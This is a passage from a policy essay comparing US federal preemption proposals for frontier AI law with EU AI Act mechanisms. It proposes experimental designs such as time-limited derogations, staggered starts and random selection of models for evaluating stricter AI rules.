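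In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed as pending in a House committee. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" suggests that existing laws might survive. The bill would also give the federal government an emergency power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The developer could ask for a quick hearing, in which the government would have to justify its order.

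On 19 November Trahan proposed an alternative, "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people better than the federal one. In EU terms, this would replace maximum harmonisation with minimum harmonisation. It would allow experiments, but somebody would have to decide whether a law with faster reporting but weaker audits was more protective overall.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the elections could bring a federal standard. The United States may thus follow the sequence that Callander and Harstad recommend, in which states experiment before the central government chooses. However, the federal government would have only about a year of experience from California to draw on, and almost none from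 New York.

### Why sandboxes don't test stricter rules

The AI Act provides for experiments in regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where a national authority helps companies develop and test AI systems for a limited time before release. The company and the authority agree on a plan. If the company follows the plan in good faith, the authority doesn't fine it for breaching the Act, though the company remains liable for any damage. The authority can stop the tests if it can't find a way to control a serious risk.

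A sandbox tests a product under the existing rules. A member state can't use one to test the effect of requiring every frontier developer to hold a licence, because companies choose whether to apply. Those that apply may also be unusually cooperative, so their experience is weak evidence of how a resistant company would behave.

A cautious authority could still learn something by inviting developers to accept extra outside tests. But it could not compel a company that declined, and it would not learn whether a compulsory rule drives models out of the country.

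The European Union learns in a different way, by introducing the Act in stages. In the recitals to the 2026 amendment, the legislators wrote that experience with the parts already in force can inform the others. They used this experience mainly to reduce burdens. Comparisons over time are also weak when the technology changes fast, because nobody can tell whether the rule or a new generation of models reduced incidents.

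### Designs for a controlled experiment

In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, Wiseman and Owen place policy experiments on a continuum of rigour, based partly on how well the experiments control for other influences. Passing a law and waiting for results ranks near the bottom. The EU could run more rigorous experiments in several ways.

| Design | Who faces the stricter rule | What it could show | Main weakness |
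|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limited derogation with compulsory evaluation | Developers that sell in a few volunteer states | Costs, faults found, withheld models | Developers may avoid small states |
| Staggered start | All states, in an order drawn by lot | Whether authorities receive and handle reports better | Developers may change their behaviour everywhere at once |
| Random selection of models | A random half of new frontier models across the EU | How often extra outside tests find missed faults | One EU body chooses the tests, so its mistakes affect all of them |
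| Evaluated training permit | Data centres in one state | Faults in security and test isolation | Few sites, and developers may train elsewhere |

A time-limited derogation is the closest to what Brandeis had in mind. For three years, the EU could let up to five member states require outside testing before release. Each state would announce beforehand what it would measure, and an independent evaluator would collect the same data in states without the rule. The extra rule would end automatically unless the EU extended it. At the end, the Commission would have to propose the rule for the whole EU or explain publicly why not.

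The existing derogation procedure can't support national experiments well, because a state introducing a new rule has to prove a problem specific to its territory. The legislators would need to add a permission to the AI Act, as they did for national limits on biometric identification. The permission should cover only stricter rules, since an experiment with weaker ones could put neighbouring countries at risk without their consent.

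The EU should also pay for part of the experiment. Agrawal and colleagues describe Oates's solution to spillovers, in which the central government gives local governments matching grants that rise with the benefit to their neighbours. The Netherlands has about 4% of the EU's population, so if a Dutch trial's results were equally useful to everyone in the EU, about 96% of the benefit would go to people in other member states. A large grant would then be reasonable, and it would make member states less tempted to wait for another country to run the trial.

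Comparing randomly selected models is probably a better way to evaluate testing itself than comparing states. The AI Office could commission extra outside tests for a random half of all new frontier models and compare the number of serious faults that came to light in each half. It wouldn't matter that models cross borders, because the comparison would be between models. Article 92 already lets the AI Office appoint experts to investigate systemic risks, though a developer could object to being evaluated only because its model was randomly selected.

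This design can't show what happens when governments disagree with the AI Office about which dangers to look for. Volunteer states could help by choosing different testers and sharing their results, while the AI Office kept the power to restrict a model throughout the EU.

A government may not need new EU law to introduce a training permit and evaluate how well it works. It could record how often inspectors found a test environment with an unintended internet connection, and whether the company had fixed it by the next visit. A few inspections could show whether the permit addressed a real weakness. Where a country has only one or two large sites, the government should publish a detailed account of each failure instead of relying on averages, and share it with other states before they allow similar tests.
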